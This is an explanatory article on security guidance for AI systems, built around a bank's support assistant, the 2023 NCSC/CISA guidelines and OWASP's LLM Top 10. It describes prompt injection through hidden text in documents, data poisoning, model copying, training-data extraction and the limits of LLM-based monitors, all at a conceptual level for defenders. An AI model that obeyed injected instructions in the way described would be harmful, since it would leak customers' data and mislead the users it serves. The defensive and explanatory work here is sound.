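# Security guidance for developers of AI systems: output guardrails and AI-specific risks

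## How securing an AI system differs from securing ordinary software

Security guidance for developers of AI systems is advice on building and running these systems so that attackers cannot misuse them, disrupt them or steal what they hold. An AI system here means a model and the software, data, tools and interfaces around it. Since 2023, cyber agencies, standards bodies, professional communities and AI companies have published such advice. Much of it repeats decades-old software security advice, because much of an AI system is ordinary software. The rest covers AI-specific risks, which are weaknesses that come from how a model learns or processes input rather than from flaws in ordinary code.

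Many AI systems contain a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). One example is a bank's customer-support assistant that takes in customers' messages, looks up their accounts and drafts replies.

### One request through a bank's assistant

Suppose a logged-in customer tells a bank's AI assistant that a shop has charged her twice, and attaches the shop's receipt. The assistant's software starts with the system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions to be polite, discuss only the bank's products, and look up an account when the question calls for it. The software then adds the customer's message, the text of the receipt, and the refund policy, which it retrieves from the bank's document store. The model receives all of this as one run of text and predicts how the text continues.

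The model's first continuation is a short structured line that requests data, giving the name of the lookup tool and an account number. An ordinary program reads that line, queries the database and appends the customer's recent transactions to the text. The model runs again and produces a draft reply that confirms the two charges and explains how to dispute one. The bank's web page then displays the draft. Two programs therefore receive model output in this exchange, and only the web page shows anything to a human.

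This is a common design. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates it with a financial assistant that uses retrieved earnings documents to answer a question about a company's net income.

### The aims and routine of conventional security

Conventional security has three aims. In the definitions NIST uses, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access to information and its disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. For the bank, this means keeping balances private, records correct and the service running. Integrity also covers the system itself, which should perform its intended function "free from unauthorized manipulation". This matters for the assistant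 because an attacker who changes what it tells customers has violated integrity even if every database record is unchanged.

The usual remedy for a flaw in code is a patch. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) describes how an organisation learns that a flaw affects its software, decides on a response, obtains and tests the patch, installs it, verifies that it took effect, and keeps checking that nobody has removed it. The organisation can instead accept the risk, put extra controls around the software, share the cost with an insurer, or uninstall the software. But only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate the flaw and leave the software's functions intact.

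The patching routine is under strain. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), and organisations may now have only hours before attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw. Faster patching also leaves less time for testing, which makes a patch more likely to break something. Still, the work on any one flaw comes to an end. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that AI tools that find flaws are worth even more to defenders than to attackers because a defender can patch the code and deny the flaw to attackers for good.

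### Threats to the assistant

Much of what can go wrong with the assistant can also go wrong with ordinary software. A thief could steal a support manager's password and read the chat transcripts, or an intruder could get in through a web server library that the bank forgot to update. Even the model can pose an ordinary threat, since it may arrive as a file from a supplier, and loading a malicious file can let an attacker run programs on the bank's machines. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the British and American cyber agencies NCSC and CISA with international partners, therefore advises developers to scan and isolate third-party models like any other untrusted code.

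AI-specific threats don't require such a flaw. The study of these threats is called adversarial machine learning, and Vassilev and colleagues classify their many variants by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. Five kinds are relevant to the assistant.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. A customer can type it directly, or it can arrive indirectly in a document, email or web page that the model processes. For example, the shop's receipt might contain hidden text that makes the assistant recommend dropping the dispute or give the customer a fraudster's phone number. This is possible because an LLM has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Indirect injection often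 harms the system's legitimate user, in this case the customer who attached the receipt.

Data poisoning means corrupting training data or user feedback so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the bank regularly retrains its assistant on replies that customers rated as helpful, fake customers could give high ratings to replies that point to a fraudulent website, and the next version would point there more often. Poisoning is hard in practice because an attacker needs some influence over training, but Vassilev and colleagues list real cases. In one of them, Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot in 2016 after it had been learning from Twitter users for less than 24 hours.

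The bank may also use models that classify inputs, such as one that checks photographs of identity documents before the assistant will discuss an account. An attacker can alter a photograph so that the model misclassifies it, even though a person would notice nothing odd or would still judge it correctly. The alterations can be simple. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the model had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had manipulated using basic image edits and no mathematical optimisation.

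An attacker can copy a bank's model by querying it and using the answers to build a substitute that behaves similarly. The bank loses the value of its investment, and the attacker gains a private copy on which to look for further weaknesses. The bank's passwords, encryption and access controls guard against theft of the model's files from its server, but they don't stop a registered customer from asking questions. The bank can limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones, but a determined and well-funded attacker can get around both measures.

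Attackers can recover training data because models memorise some of it. If the bank trained its assistant on real support chats, a stranger's question might bring up another customer's phone number. Sometimes an attacker learns only that a particular person's record was in the training set, but even that is harmful if the set consisted of customers in debt counselling. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models output information such as email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, although the model may attach an address to the wrong person.

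### Why these weaknesses often have no patch

When an intruder exploits a flaw in a web server's library, an engineer can find the faulty lines and replace them. An assistant that follows instructions hidden in a receipt has no equivalent lines to fix. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical values adjusted during training, and the learned tendency that makes it follow a customer's request also makes it follow the hidden instructions. Developers can train the model further on examples of the attack. This changes the probabilities of its responses, which can make the attack less likely to work but may also affect how the model handles harmless requests. Classifiers have long shown a similar trade-off, in which training on manipulated examples makes a model more resistant to manipulation but usually somewhat less accurate on normal input.

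Testing is also harder. Someone testing an ordinary patch knows what should happen, such as a malformed request now producing an error message. But nobody can list every correct reply to a customer whom a shop has charged twice, because many wordings would be acceptable and many others would be wrong in small but important ways. The attacks are just as open-ended, so if the bank tries 10,000 injected messages and all of them fail, it knows the system resisted those messages but can be less sure about the next one.

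Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and they cite theoretical results that limit what several common defences can achieve. Developers therefore adopt defences because they seem to work, and such defences have a poor record. One team got past 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another defeated 13 published defences by tailoring its attacks to each one. Those results come from research on classifiers, and defences for LLMs may not fail in the same way. But they show that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

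Some AI-specific risks have firm remedies. If the bank keeps customer chats out of training, nobody can recover them from the model. If it needs to train on them, it can use differential privacy, a family of methods that put a mathematical bound on how much an output can reveal about any single record. Developers often choose loose settings to preserve accuracy, however, and the bound may then offer little protection. A bank that downloads training data can detect a substitution by comparing the files with cryptographic fingerprints from the publisher. Prompt injection has no comparable remedy yet, so the bank has to use the other responses that Souppaya and Scarfone list, which are mostly to add controls around the model or to decide not to use an LLM for the task.

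### Output guardrails, output handling and action limits

Writers tend to use the word "guardrail" for all of these controls, whether a line in the system prompt, a filter on incoming messages, a check on outgoing text or a restriction on tools. Three of the controls that act on the model's output, or on what the system does with it, need separate names because they stop different things. Suppose the hidden text in the receipt has worked, and the assistant's draft reply now contains another customer's account number and code that a web browser would run.

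An output guardrail checks what the model produces before it reaches a user or another program, and can block, change or flag it. The bank's guardrail might look for account numbers that do not belong to the logged-in customer and remove them. It could be a fixed rule or a second model that judges the text. Either one will miss some bad outputs and stop some good ones, such as a reply that gives a customer her own account number in a format the rule does not recognise. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly blocks or flags. At a bank with many thousands of conversations a day, even a low rate will disrupt a noticeable number of them.

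Output handling is how the receiving program treats the model's output. The web page can encode the draft so that the browser displays the code as text instead of running it. The lookup program can reject anything not formatted as an account number. Neither step requires judging what the text means, so clever phrasing does not help an attacker. But the page would still display the other customer's number, because it is well-formed text.

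An action limit is a restriction outside the model on what the system can do, such as permissions, allow lists or required human approval. The bank's lookup service could return records for the logged-in customer only, whatever account number the model requests. Then the other customer's number could not have entered the conversation through the lookup tool, and no later check would have to catch it. The bank could also require an employee to approve every refund. Action limits don't help when the assistant quotes the wrong interest rate, because the bank has to let it answer customers.

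The system prompt's instruction not to reveal other customers' details is worth having, but the model processes it as text alongside the injected text and may follow the injected text instead.

Action limits apply least privilege, a principle much older than LLMs that gives each component only the access its task needs. NIST's glossary entry for the term extends this to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes the assistant. The principle rules out the shortcut of giving the assistant a single database login that opens every account and relying on the model to select the right one.

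The other old principle is defence in depth, which means using several overlapping protections so that one failure does not compromise the whole system. NIST's *defense-in-depth* entry describes barriers that combine people, technology and operations, while Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of official definitions, includes a plainer description of several layers guarding against the failure of a single component. How much the layers add depends on whether they fail together. Two checks that each miss one bad draft in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but the second check adds nothing if both miss the same drafts. This is a concern when one language model monitors another. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Combining a guardrail with an action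 limit reduces this problem, because a database permission does not depend on how a model interprets a sentence.

### Security and content safety

Developers often use the same kinds of filters for security and for content safety, which concerns whether output is harmful, abusive or otherwise unacceptable, whoever caused it. The two fields differ in scope, and NCSC and CISA, for instance, leave safety and fairness testing out of their guidelines. The bank has a content-safety problem if the assistant insults a customer without provocation, even though no attacker is involved. If an injected instruction makes the assistant disclose a balance in a courteous and accurate sentence, the bank has a security breach that a filter for offensive language would not detect.

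They overlap when a user deliberately gets around the restrictions that a system's owner has put on it. Vassilev and colleagues call this goal "misuse enablement" and list it alongside violations of availability, integrity and privacy. For example, a fraudster might coax the assistant into writing a scam email in the bank's own style. The harm lies in the content, but the fraudster has defeated a control to obtain it, using techniques that resemble those of other prompt injection. Research on content filters is therefore relevant to security, particularly research on how well a filter withstands deliberate attempts to evade it. However, the results depend on what the filter is meant to catch, so its success rate against requests for scam emails is not an estimate of how often it would catch a stray account number.

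## The 2023 international guidelines for secure AI system development

On 27 November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, a 20-page document endorsed by agencies from 18 countries. The NCSC described it as the first guidance of its kind to be agreed globally. The document covers the whole life of an AI system, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring a running product, but it addresses output guardrails in only one conditional line.

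### Authors, contributors and audience

The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work and developed the text with CISA. According to the NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, 21 other agencies and ministries took part, including at least one from every G7 country. The signatories include the US National Security Agency, the FBI, Chile's government incident response team and Nigeria's information technology agency, but none are from China or India.

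The acknowledgements list seventeen outside organisations that contributed. Eleven are AI or technology companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. SC Magazine, a trade publication, also named Amazon, but the acknowledgements do not. Several of these companies sell models that other businesses build on, so they were helping to write advice about their own duties. This gave the agencies access to people who run such systems, but it also gave the companies a reason to prefer loose wording. The document does not record who proposed what.

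The guidelines are for "providers", meaning any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank with the customer-support assistant is therefore a provider even if it rents the model from an AI company through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. NCSC and CISA wrote the guidelines mainly for organisations like this bank, but they also urge managers, data scientists and the people responsible for an organisation's risks to read them. The guidelines cover all machine learning, and CISA stressed in its announcement that this means every type of AI system, not only the most advanced models. They do not cover a fraud check that runs on hand-written rules.

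### The answer to "Why is AI security different?"

The agencies write that AI systems have new types of vulnerability, which developers need to consider alongside standard cyber threats. An attacker who exploits them might degrade a model's classifications or predictions, let users perform unauthorised actions, or extract sensitive information about the model. The agencies' two examples of such attacks are prompt injection and data poisoning.

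The guidelines address AI-specific risks alongside standard security threats. The agencies aligned them with NIST's framework for secure software development and the NCSC's existing advice to software developers. Much of the guidance would suit any software product, such as vetting suppliers, restricting access, keeping logs and planning for incidents. The guidelines also define adversarial machine learning broadly enough to include attacks on the hardware, software, workflows and supply chains around a model, so the term can cover both a tampered software library and an instruction hidden in a shop's receipt.

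The agencies do not mention that the bank could patch the library but not the model. They mention prompt injection once, without explaining why it is so hard to fix. Developers who read only this document would learn that AI brings extra threats, but might not realise that some of these will remain even after they take every recommended step.

### Advice for the four stages

Most of the advice describes, in the second person and present tense, a provider that already follows it. For example, one piece of design advice is "You are confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI." This makes the document easy to read as a self-assessment, although it has no scores or levels.

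**Design.** Providers start with threat modelling, which means working out how somemight attack a system and what would follow. The agencies ask them to assess the effects on the system, its users, the organisation and wider society if an AI component is compromised or behaves unexpectedly, and to document their decisions. NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a longer companion text that helps underpin the guidelines, has more usable questions. What would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose? How would anyone notice, given that the model cannot be relied on to report it? What would the rest of the system do if the model stopped working as intended? The bank should put its strongest controls around issuing refunds, because a wrongly issued refund costs money, while a badly explained refund policy leads to a phone call.

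The companion text also suggests rule-based controls outside the model, such as explicit if-then rules. These are deterministic safeguards because ordinary software enforces them without relying on a model's judgment.

At the design stage, developers choose whether to train a model, adapt an existing one or rent one. The guidelines advise them to treat third-party models as untrusted code, and a note links to a public demonstration in which a malicious TensorFlow model file ran an attacker's program. Renting avoids that danger but sends data to another company. The agencies suggest, for example, that users log in and confirm before the system passes potentially sensitive information to an outside service. They add that a simpler model may be better where people need to interpret its outputs, and that providers should clean incoming data, including any user feedback they use for training.

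**Development.** Suppliers of AI components should meet the standards that an organisation sets for its other software, and critical systems need an alternative to switch to if a supplier does not meet them. Providers should also track their AI-related assets. A conventional inventory might miss some of these, such as prompts, user feedback and internal assessments of how a model fails, which would help an attacker.

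Under the guidelines, providers document the purpose, limits, guardrails and likely failure modes of each model, dataset and system prompt, along with where the training data came from. If the bank's assistant starts recommending an unfamiliar website, engineers can use good records to find out which feedback went into the latest training run and return to an earlier version. Without good records, they may not know which version was sound. The agencies expect many providers to be behind on this work because AI teams develop quickly and lack well-established protocols, and they ask providers to track any shortcuts taken.

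**Deployment.** As soon as training ends, the provider computes cryptographic hashes of the model files and datasets and shares them so that customers can detect substituted files. The check detects only tampering that happens after hashing. If the training data had already been poisoned, the hashes would still match, because they were computed from the poisoned data and the model trained on it.

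The agencies also ask for controls on the query interface that detect and prevent attempts to access confidential information, but they suggest no particular limits. For very sensitive data, they mention differential privacy but warn that theoretical guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply.

The agencies advise providers to evaluate a system's security before release, using methods "such as benchmarking and red teaming", and then to tell users about known limitations. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system fail. The agencies set no pass mark or minimum amount of testing, and they do not say whether the testers should be independent of the provider. They are firmer about incidents after release, which providers should regard as inevitable. Providers should also train staff to respond to AI-related incidents and give customers good audit logs at no extra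 charge.

**Operation and maintenance.** Providers measure outputs to spot sudden and gradual changes, which can come from attacks or from ordinary shifts in the data. They also log inputs, as far as privacy law allows. If the assistant gave a customer a fraudster's phone number, investigators could find the receipt that caused it in the log. The log would also contain customers' account details, so the agencies tell providers to protect logs as sensitive data.

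The guidelines advise providers to treat major updates like new versions and test them accordingly, because changes to data, models or prompts can change a system's behaviour. If a bank employee rewrites one line of the system prompt, the assistant may respond differently to injected text, even though no code has changed. Its responses may also change when the AI company replaces the model behind its API, and the bank's earlier tests covered only the old model. NCSC and CISA want automatic updates by default, which would make this problem worse, but they also ask suppliers to offer preview access and versioned APIs so that customers can test a change before relying on it.

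### The clause on guardrails

The guidelines' advice on guardrails appears under the design stage, in a list of examples of how AI-specific risks should inform "decisions around user interaction". The full advice is "if necessary, your system provides effective guardrails around model outputs". The guidelines mention guardrails in only one other place, as an item for the provider's documentation.

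The guidelines also recommend giving users usable outputs without needless detail that could help an attacker. For example, a model that checks identity documents might return only "accepted" or "rejected" and omit its confidence score, which would help someone adjusting a manipulated photograph. If AI components need to trigger actions, such as amending files or sending output to external systems, the provider should restrict the possible actions and add fail-safes where necessary. The guidelines also advise applying least privilege.

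The action limits and the guardrails each depend on a condition. Whether the assistant triggers actions is clear from the bank's design, but whether it needs guardrails is a matter of judgment, and the agencies offer no criteria beyond the general instruction to model threats. Because the document covers all machine learning, it had to make guardrails conditional. For example, a model that forecasts how much cash a branch will need produces a number, and a guardrail could catch little except an implausible value. Still, the agencies could have named situations that normally require guardrails, such as when a model reads documents from strangers and replies to the public.

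The guidelines also do not define a guardrail. SC Magazine reasonably took a guardrail's purpose to be preventing leaks of sensitive data, but the clause does not say this. Another reader might think of a filter for abusive language, or of encoding the output so that a browser cannot run it as code. The reference to user interaction suggests checks on what people see, but the first output of the bank's assistant goes to a database lookup program. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine went through the recommendations stage by stage for its clients in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* but did not mention guardrails.

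"Effective" is the hardest word to apply because the agencies do not specify which attacks a guardrail must stop, how many bad outputs it may let through, or how many harmless replies it may block. They also name nobody to decide, so in practice the provider judges its own work. The agencies advise testing whole models, applications and systems before release, but do not call for a separate attack on the guardrail by testers who know how it works. This omission matters because published defences have so often failed once researchers tailored attacks to them. The reading list includes six open-source projects for security testing, among them IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Prompt Bench, but no standard for an acceptable result.

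Two banks could follow the clause in different ways. One might add a sentence to its system prompt telling the assistant never to disclose other customers' details. The other might run each reply through a separate filter, measure the filter's false positive rate and pay a red team to try to get past it. Both could truthfully say they had put in guardrails they considered effective. Least privilege is also a general principle, but it allows less variation in what counts as compliance, because an auditor can read the permissions and see which accounts the lookup service can open.

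### Responsibility along the supply chain

The guidelines are more demanding about who should be responsible for security. In the simplest case, a provider builds and runs a system and a user types into it. The agencies say this is becoming less common because providers incorporate models, data and remote services from other companies. For example, a bank that uses an AI company's model to serve its customers is both a user of that model and a provider to those customers.

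Users in this wider sense often cannot see enough of a component, or do not know enough about it, to assess its risks. NCSC and CISA conclude that component providers should take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the chain. Providers should build in controls where they can and make the most secure setting the default. Where they cannot mitigate a risk, they should tell users further down the chain what risk those users and their own users are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely.

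For AI-specific risks, the last part may matter most. The AI company cannot guarantee that its model will never follow instructions hidden in a document, so it should tell the bank this and advise it to restrict the assistant's tools. The bank can then decide whether to let the assistant read attachments. Warning the bank is better than saying nothing, but it passes the remaining risk to the bank. The agencies also set no standard for how prominent or specific a warning has to be, so a supplier could bury it in the technical documentation. The bank might also have little choice if every model on the market came with the same warning.

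The agencies also want AI cyber security risks treated as critical where a compromise could cause physical or reputational damage, a significant loss of business operations, a leak of confidential information or legal trouble. Almost any system at a bank meets at least one of those conditions, so the category doesn't help a bank much in deciding what to fix first.

Davis Wright Tremaine connects the rule to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which sought to move responsibility for software security from users to producers and called for legislation to prevent software providers from disclaiming liability for vulnerabilities. The guidelines share the aim of shifting responsibility but create no liability, so if the AI company fails to warn the bank, the bank would have to rely on its contract or another law.

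### The case for voluntary advice, and its critics

The officials behind the guidelines presented the agreement itself as an achievement. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, told Reuters in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2023) that it was the first affirmation she had seen that AI capabilities "should not just be about cool features" and speed to market. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, had warned in June 2023 about the dangers of adding security to AI systems years later. On this view, the agencies could not wait for legislatures and needed to reach developers while they were still settling their designs.

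Speed and the number of countries involved both favoured general wording. The guidelines came out less than four weeks after the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W presented them as complementing a G7 code of conduct and building on the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the US government. Eighteen countries with different laws could endorse common good practices more easily than common duties. The NCSC could not have imposed duties anyway, since it is a technical authority without regulatory powers.

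General advice can also stay useful for longer. The guidelines do not mention AI agents, which plan and take actions through tools with little or no human intervention, but the advice to restrict the actions that AI components can trigger applies directly to them. More detailed advice, written for the chatbots of 2023, might be less useful now.

The guidelines are voluntary, but they may gain some legal force indirectly. Many American laws require companies to use "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that what this means for AI was unsettled. Soon after the guidelines were published, the firm suggested that regulators might use them as a baseline, and advised developers to compare their practices with them. It did not cite a regulator that had already used them this way.

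Critics doubted that companies would do much in the meantime. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Chris Hughes, chief security adviser at the software security company Endor Labs and a CISA fellow, called the document a helpful source of best practices. But he said the largest challenge was that following it is "still largely voluntary", and contrasted it with EU guidance that uses the word "must". Reuters similarly reported that few government initiatives on AI "carry teeth", and noted that the agreement avoided the questions of which uses of AI are appropriate and how developers gather their data.

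Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, liked the focus on AI and security but found the guidance "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". The guardrail clause is vague in this way, but other parts are more practical, particularly the instructions to hash model files once training ends and to offer versioned APIs, which an engineer could act on the same day.

Hughes also thought the document would help organisations that did not know where to start with AI, but not those that already had decent security. That is fair for the sections on suppliers, access control and incidents, where an experienced bank would recognise its own policies. It is less fair for the advice on changed prompts or training on user feedback, which may be new even to a team that is very good at conventional security. The main problem for an experienced bank is that the guidelines give too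 little detail on what it doesn't already know, such as how to test a guardrail.

Joseph Carson, chief security scientist at the security company Delinea, was more positive. He praised the guidelines' clearly defined scope and hoped that wider endorsement would eventually lead to regulation and accountability. Carson and Hughes thus agreed that voluntary advice was insufficient in the long run, and differed mainly over how valuable the guidelines were as a first step.

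Making the guidelines binding would not by itself have fixed their vagueness. A law that required "effective guardrails" where "necessary" would leave a regulator and a bank to argue over what both words mean. Another problem is that the agencies cite no measurements of how much their recommended controls reduce the threats, and for several controls, including output guardrails, little such evidence existed in 2023. The notes do cite research showing that attackers can copy a model through its API or reconstruct its training data, which supports the claim that the threats are real.

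### The guidelines since 2023

NCSC and CISA promised to review the guidelines regularly and asked for feedback on how organisations had implemented them, but they do not appear to have revised the text. The copy on the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) website, as archived in April 2026, listed 27 November 2023 as both its publication date and its last update.

The agencies have instead added new documents. In April 2024 several of them issued joint guidance on protecting AI systems and responding to malicious activity. New Zealand's cyber agency described it as expanding on the earlier guidelines (NCSC-NZ, 2024). *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (NCSC-NZ, 2025) introduced another joint publication, on the data that organisations use to train, test and operate AI. In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on agents, which included a warning not to rely solely on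 safeguards built into a model, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

The NCSC's slide presentation *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists the 2023 guidelines as the first stage of a project that led to two more specific documents, a voluntary British code of practice and then a European technical standard. The code has a principle on disposing of data and models, which the guidelines cover only in a passing reference to decommissioning.

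The British government consulted on a draft of that code and received 123 responses. About 80 per cent supported its general approach, and the main request was for more guidance on how to implement it. Thacker had made a similar complaint about the guidelines. The government responded with *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which links detailed actions to examples of AI systems and cites the 2023 guidelines.

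## OWASP's advice on handling model output

The 2023 guidelines left providers to decide what effective guardrails around model outputs would be. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) gives more specific advice on how other software should then treat the output. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on application security, and it is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its guidance has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article from a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

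Since 2023 OWASP has also published a Top 10 for LLM applications. The third and newest edition came out in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it.

### The ten risks and their ranking

In earlier editions, practitioners' votes alone decided the order of the list. For the 2026 edition, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so that a single year of imperfect data could not overturn the experts' consensus. The leaders kept the list at ten entries and put new problems, such as instructions hidden in images, under existing headings because they thought thin new categories would fragment it.

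| 2026 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel nobody authorised | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is compromised | 3 |
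| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data or tuning makes the model misbehave | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False but credible output influences a decision or an action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract the system prompt or other text meant only for the model | 7 |
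| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the similarity search that selects text for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses model output without proper checks | 5 |

The new order can confuse anyone who cites the entries by number. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese IT forum, reports that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest more than a week after the new one appeared.

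### Model output as untrusted input

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the full entry from the previous edition, defines the weakness as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that acts on unchecked output gives that person indirect access to its functions. OWASP's first recommendation is to treat the model "as any other user" and validate whatever it sends to back-end software.

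The comparison with a user is inexact at the bank because the assistant's draft reply draws on text from the customer, the shop that issued the receipt and the employees who wrote the refund policy. A program that receives the draft cannot reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence, so it should trust the draft no more than it would trust the shop. Developers can easily overlook this because the draft comes from the bank's own server, not from a form that a stranger filled in. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* describes the mistake as one in which an application "trusts LLM output too much".

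In OWASP's examples, the systems that receive the output interpret it as well as store or display it. A command line may run the output, a browser may execute it, or a program may use it to build a file path or an email. The consequences range from hostile code in a customer's browser to an attacker running programs on the bank's servers. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in its article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the 2026 edition adds terminals and code editors, where special character sequences can have effects beyond the visible text.

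### A web page, a database and a disputes program

Suppose again that hidden text in the shop's receipt has put browser code into the assistant's draft. If the bank's web page inserts the draft unencoded, the customer's browser runs the code within her logged-in session, an attack known as cross-site scripting. To prevent this, the page encodes the draft by replacing the characters that mark code with equivalents that the browser displays as text. OWASP recommends matching the encoding to where the text will go, because a page's body, a script and a web address follow different rules. Eric reports that the 2026 edition keeps this advice.

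If the bank wants formatting such as bold text, links or images to work, the page cannot treat the whole draft as plain text. Images need particular care because browsers fetch them automatically, and an image's address can carry private text from the conversation to an outside server. The 2026 edition now explicitly covers this kind of leak. Among other protections, OWASP recommends a strict content security policy, a set of rules from the website that limits where the browser may load content from. The bank could allow bold text but permit images only from its own servers.

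The second receiver is the database behind the lookup tool. An unsafe lookup program would paste the account number supplied by the model into a database command, so a hostile "account number" could change the command. With a parameterised query, the developer writes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the number. The program sends the command and the number separately, and the database treats the number only as a value to search for. If the model supplies something other than an account number, the search finds no matching account.

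Some applications let the model write the whole database command, which helps with questions the developers did not foresee. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user of such a system asks it to delete every table. A parameterised query offers little protection here because the model writes the command as well as the value. The bank can instead give the lookup program a read-only database account, so that the database refuses any deletion. But a read-only account may still let the program read every customer's records, so the bank also needs to restrict each lookup to the logged-in customer.

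The third receiver is a program that expects structured data. Suppose the assistant can open a dispute by sending a record to the bank's disputes program. The developers write a schema, a fixed description of a valid record. It might require a transaction number of a certain length, an amount in pounds and pence, and one of six permitted reasons. Ordinary code compares the model's output with the schema and rejects any record that has a missing field, an extra field or a forbidden value. The blogger chipkkang9 points out in *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* that this stops commands or unexpected instructions in the output from reaching later programs. Rejection is safer than automatic repair, which would involve guessing what the record should have contained. The disputes program can prompt the model to try again and pass the case to an employee if the second attempt also fails.

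A schema offers little protection where it allows free text. If the record includes a note for staff, browser code in that note could pass validation and then run when an employee opens the dispute, possibly with much wider access than a customer has. The staff page therefore has to encode the note, even though the disputes program has already accepted the record.

### Why these controls withstand a manipulated model

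Web developers have long used encoding and parameterised queries against hostile text typed into forms, and the same controls apply when the text comes from a model. OWASP refers readers for details to its Application Security Verification Standard, a general list of controls for web software. Respan explains that the controls work because databases can separate commands from values, and browsers can separate code from text for display. An LLM cannot separate instructions from data, so developers have no equivalent of a parameterised query for the prompt.

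The controls therefore hold even if an attacker dictates every word the model writes. Developers can test them without the model by feeding hostile text directly to the web page. If the page runs code in that text, they have found an ordinary bug and can patch it. The 2026 edition gives the same advice for the whole system: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead arrange the surrounding software so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. But this requires them to find every program that receives the model's output, and a bank that protects its customer page may forget the tool its engineers use to read the logs.

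Model-written code is harder to handle because the developer wants it to run. OWASP warns in its 2025 entry that an AI coding assistant may introduce database flaws or recommend software packages that do not exist, which could lead developers to download malicious ones. The remedy is to review the code carefully and check every suggested package. Respan reports that the 2026 edition extends the entry to insecure code that assistants generate at scale. Code review is less reliable than a correctly written parameterised query, because reviewers have to judge what the code does and can miss a flaw.

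### Output that is false, confidential or harmful

The hidden text could instead make the assistant give the customer a fraudster's phone number. The draft contains no code, so the web page encodes it correctly and still shows her the number. A wrong refund deadline or another customer's balance would reach her the same way. Encoding and validation keep software from misinterpreting text, but they do not establish that the text is true or that this customer should see it.

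Fixed rules can catch some of these errors if the bank has reliable data to check against. The disputes program can look up the transaction and reject a record that gives the wrong amount. The web page can add the bank's official phone number itself, so the model never needs to supply one. Rules help less with an explanation of the refund policy, which has no single correct wording. OWASP treats false output as a separate risk, misinformation, and advises developers to base answers on current, authoritative sources and to have claims verified before the system acts on them. Output guardrails can catch some of the remaining problems.

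The entry on sensitive information disclosure shows that a guardrail would have to cover many outputs. Respan lists the final reply, the requests that a model sends to tools, its written reasoning, retrieved documents, logs and even response times. OWASP advises applying the same classification and redaction rules to all of them. If the bank's assistant searches the web for a shop and includes the customer's account number in the search, the number has left the bank before there is a reply for a guardrail to check. Keeping unnecessary data away from the model is safer, and Eric notes that the 2026 edition recommends least privilege for data sources.

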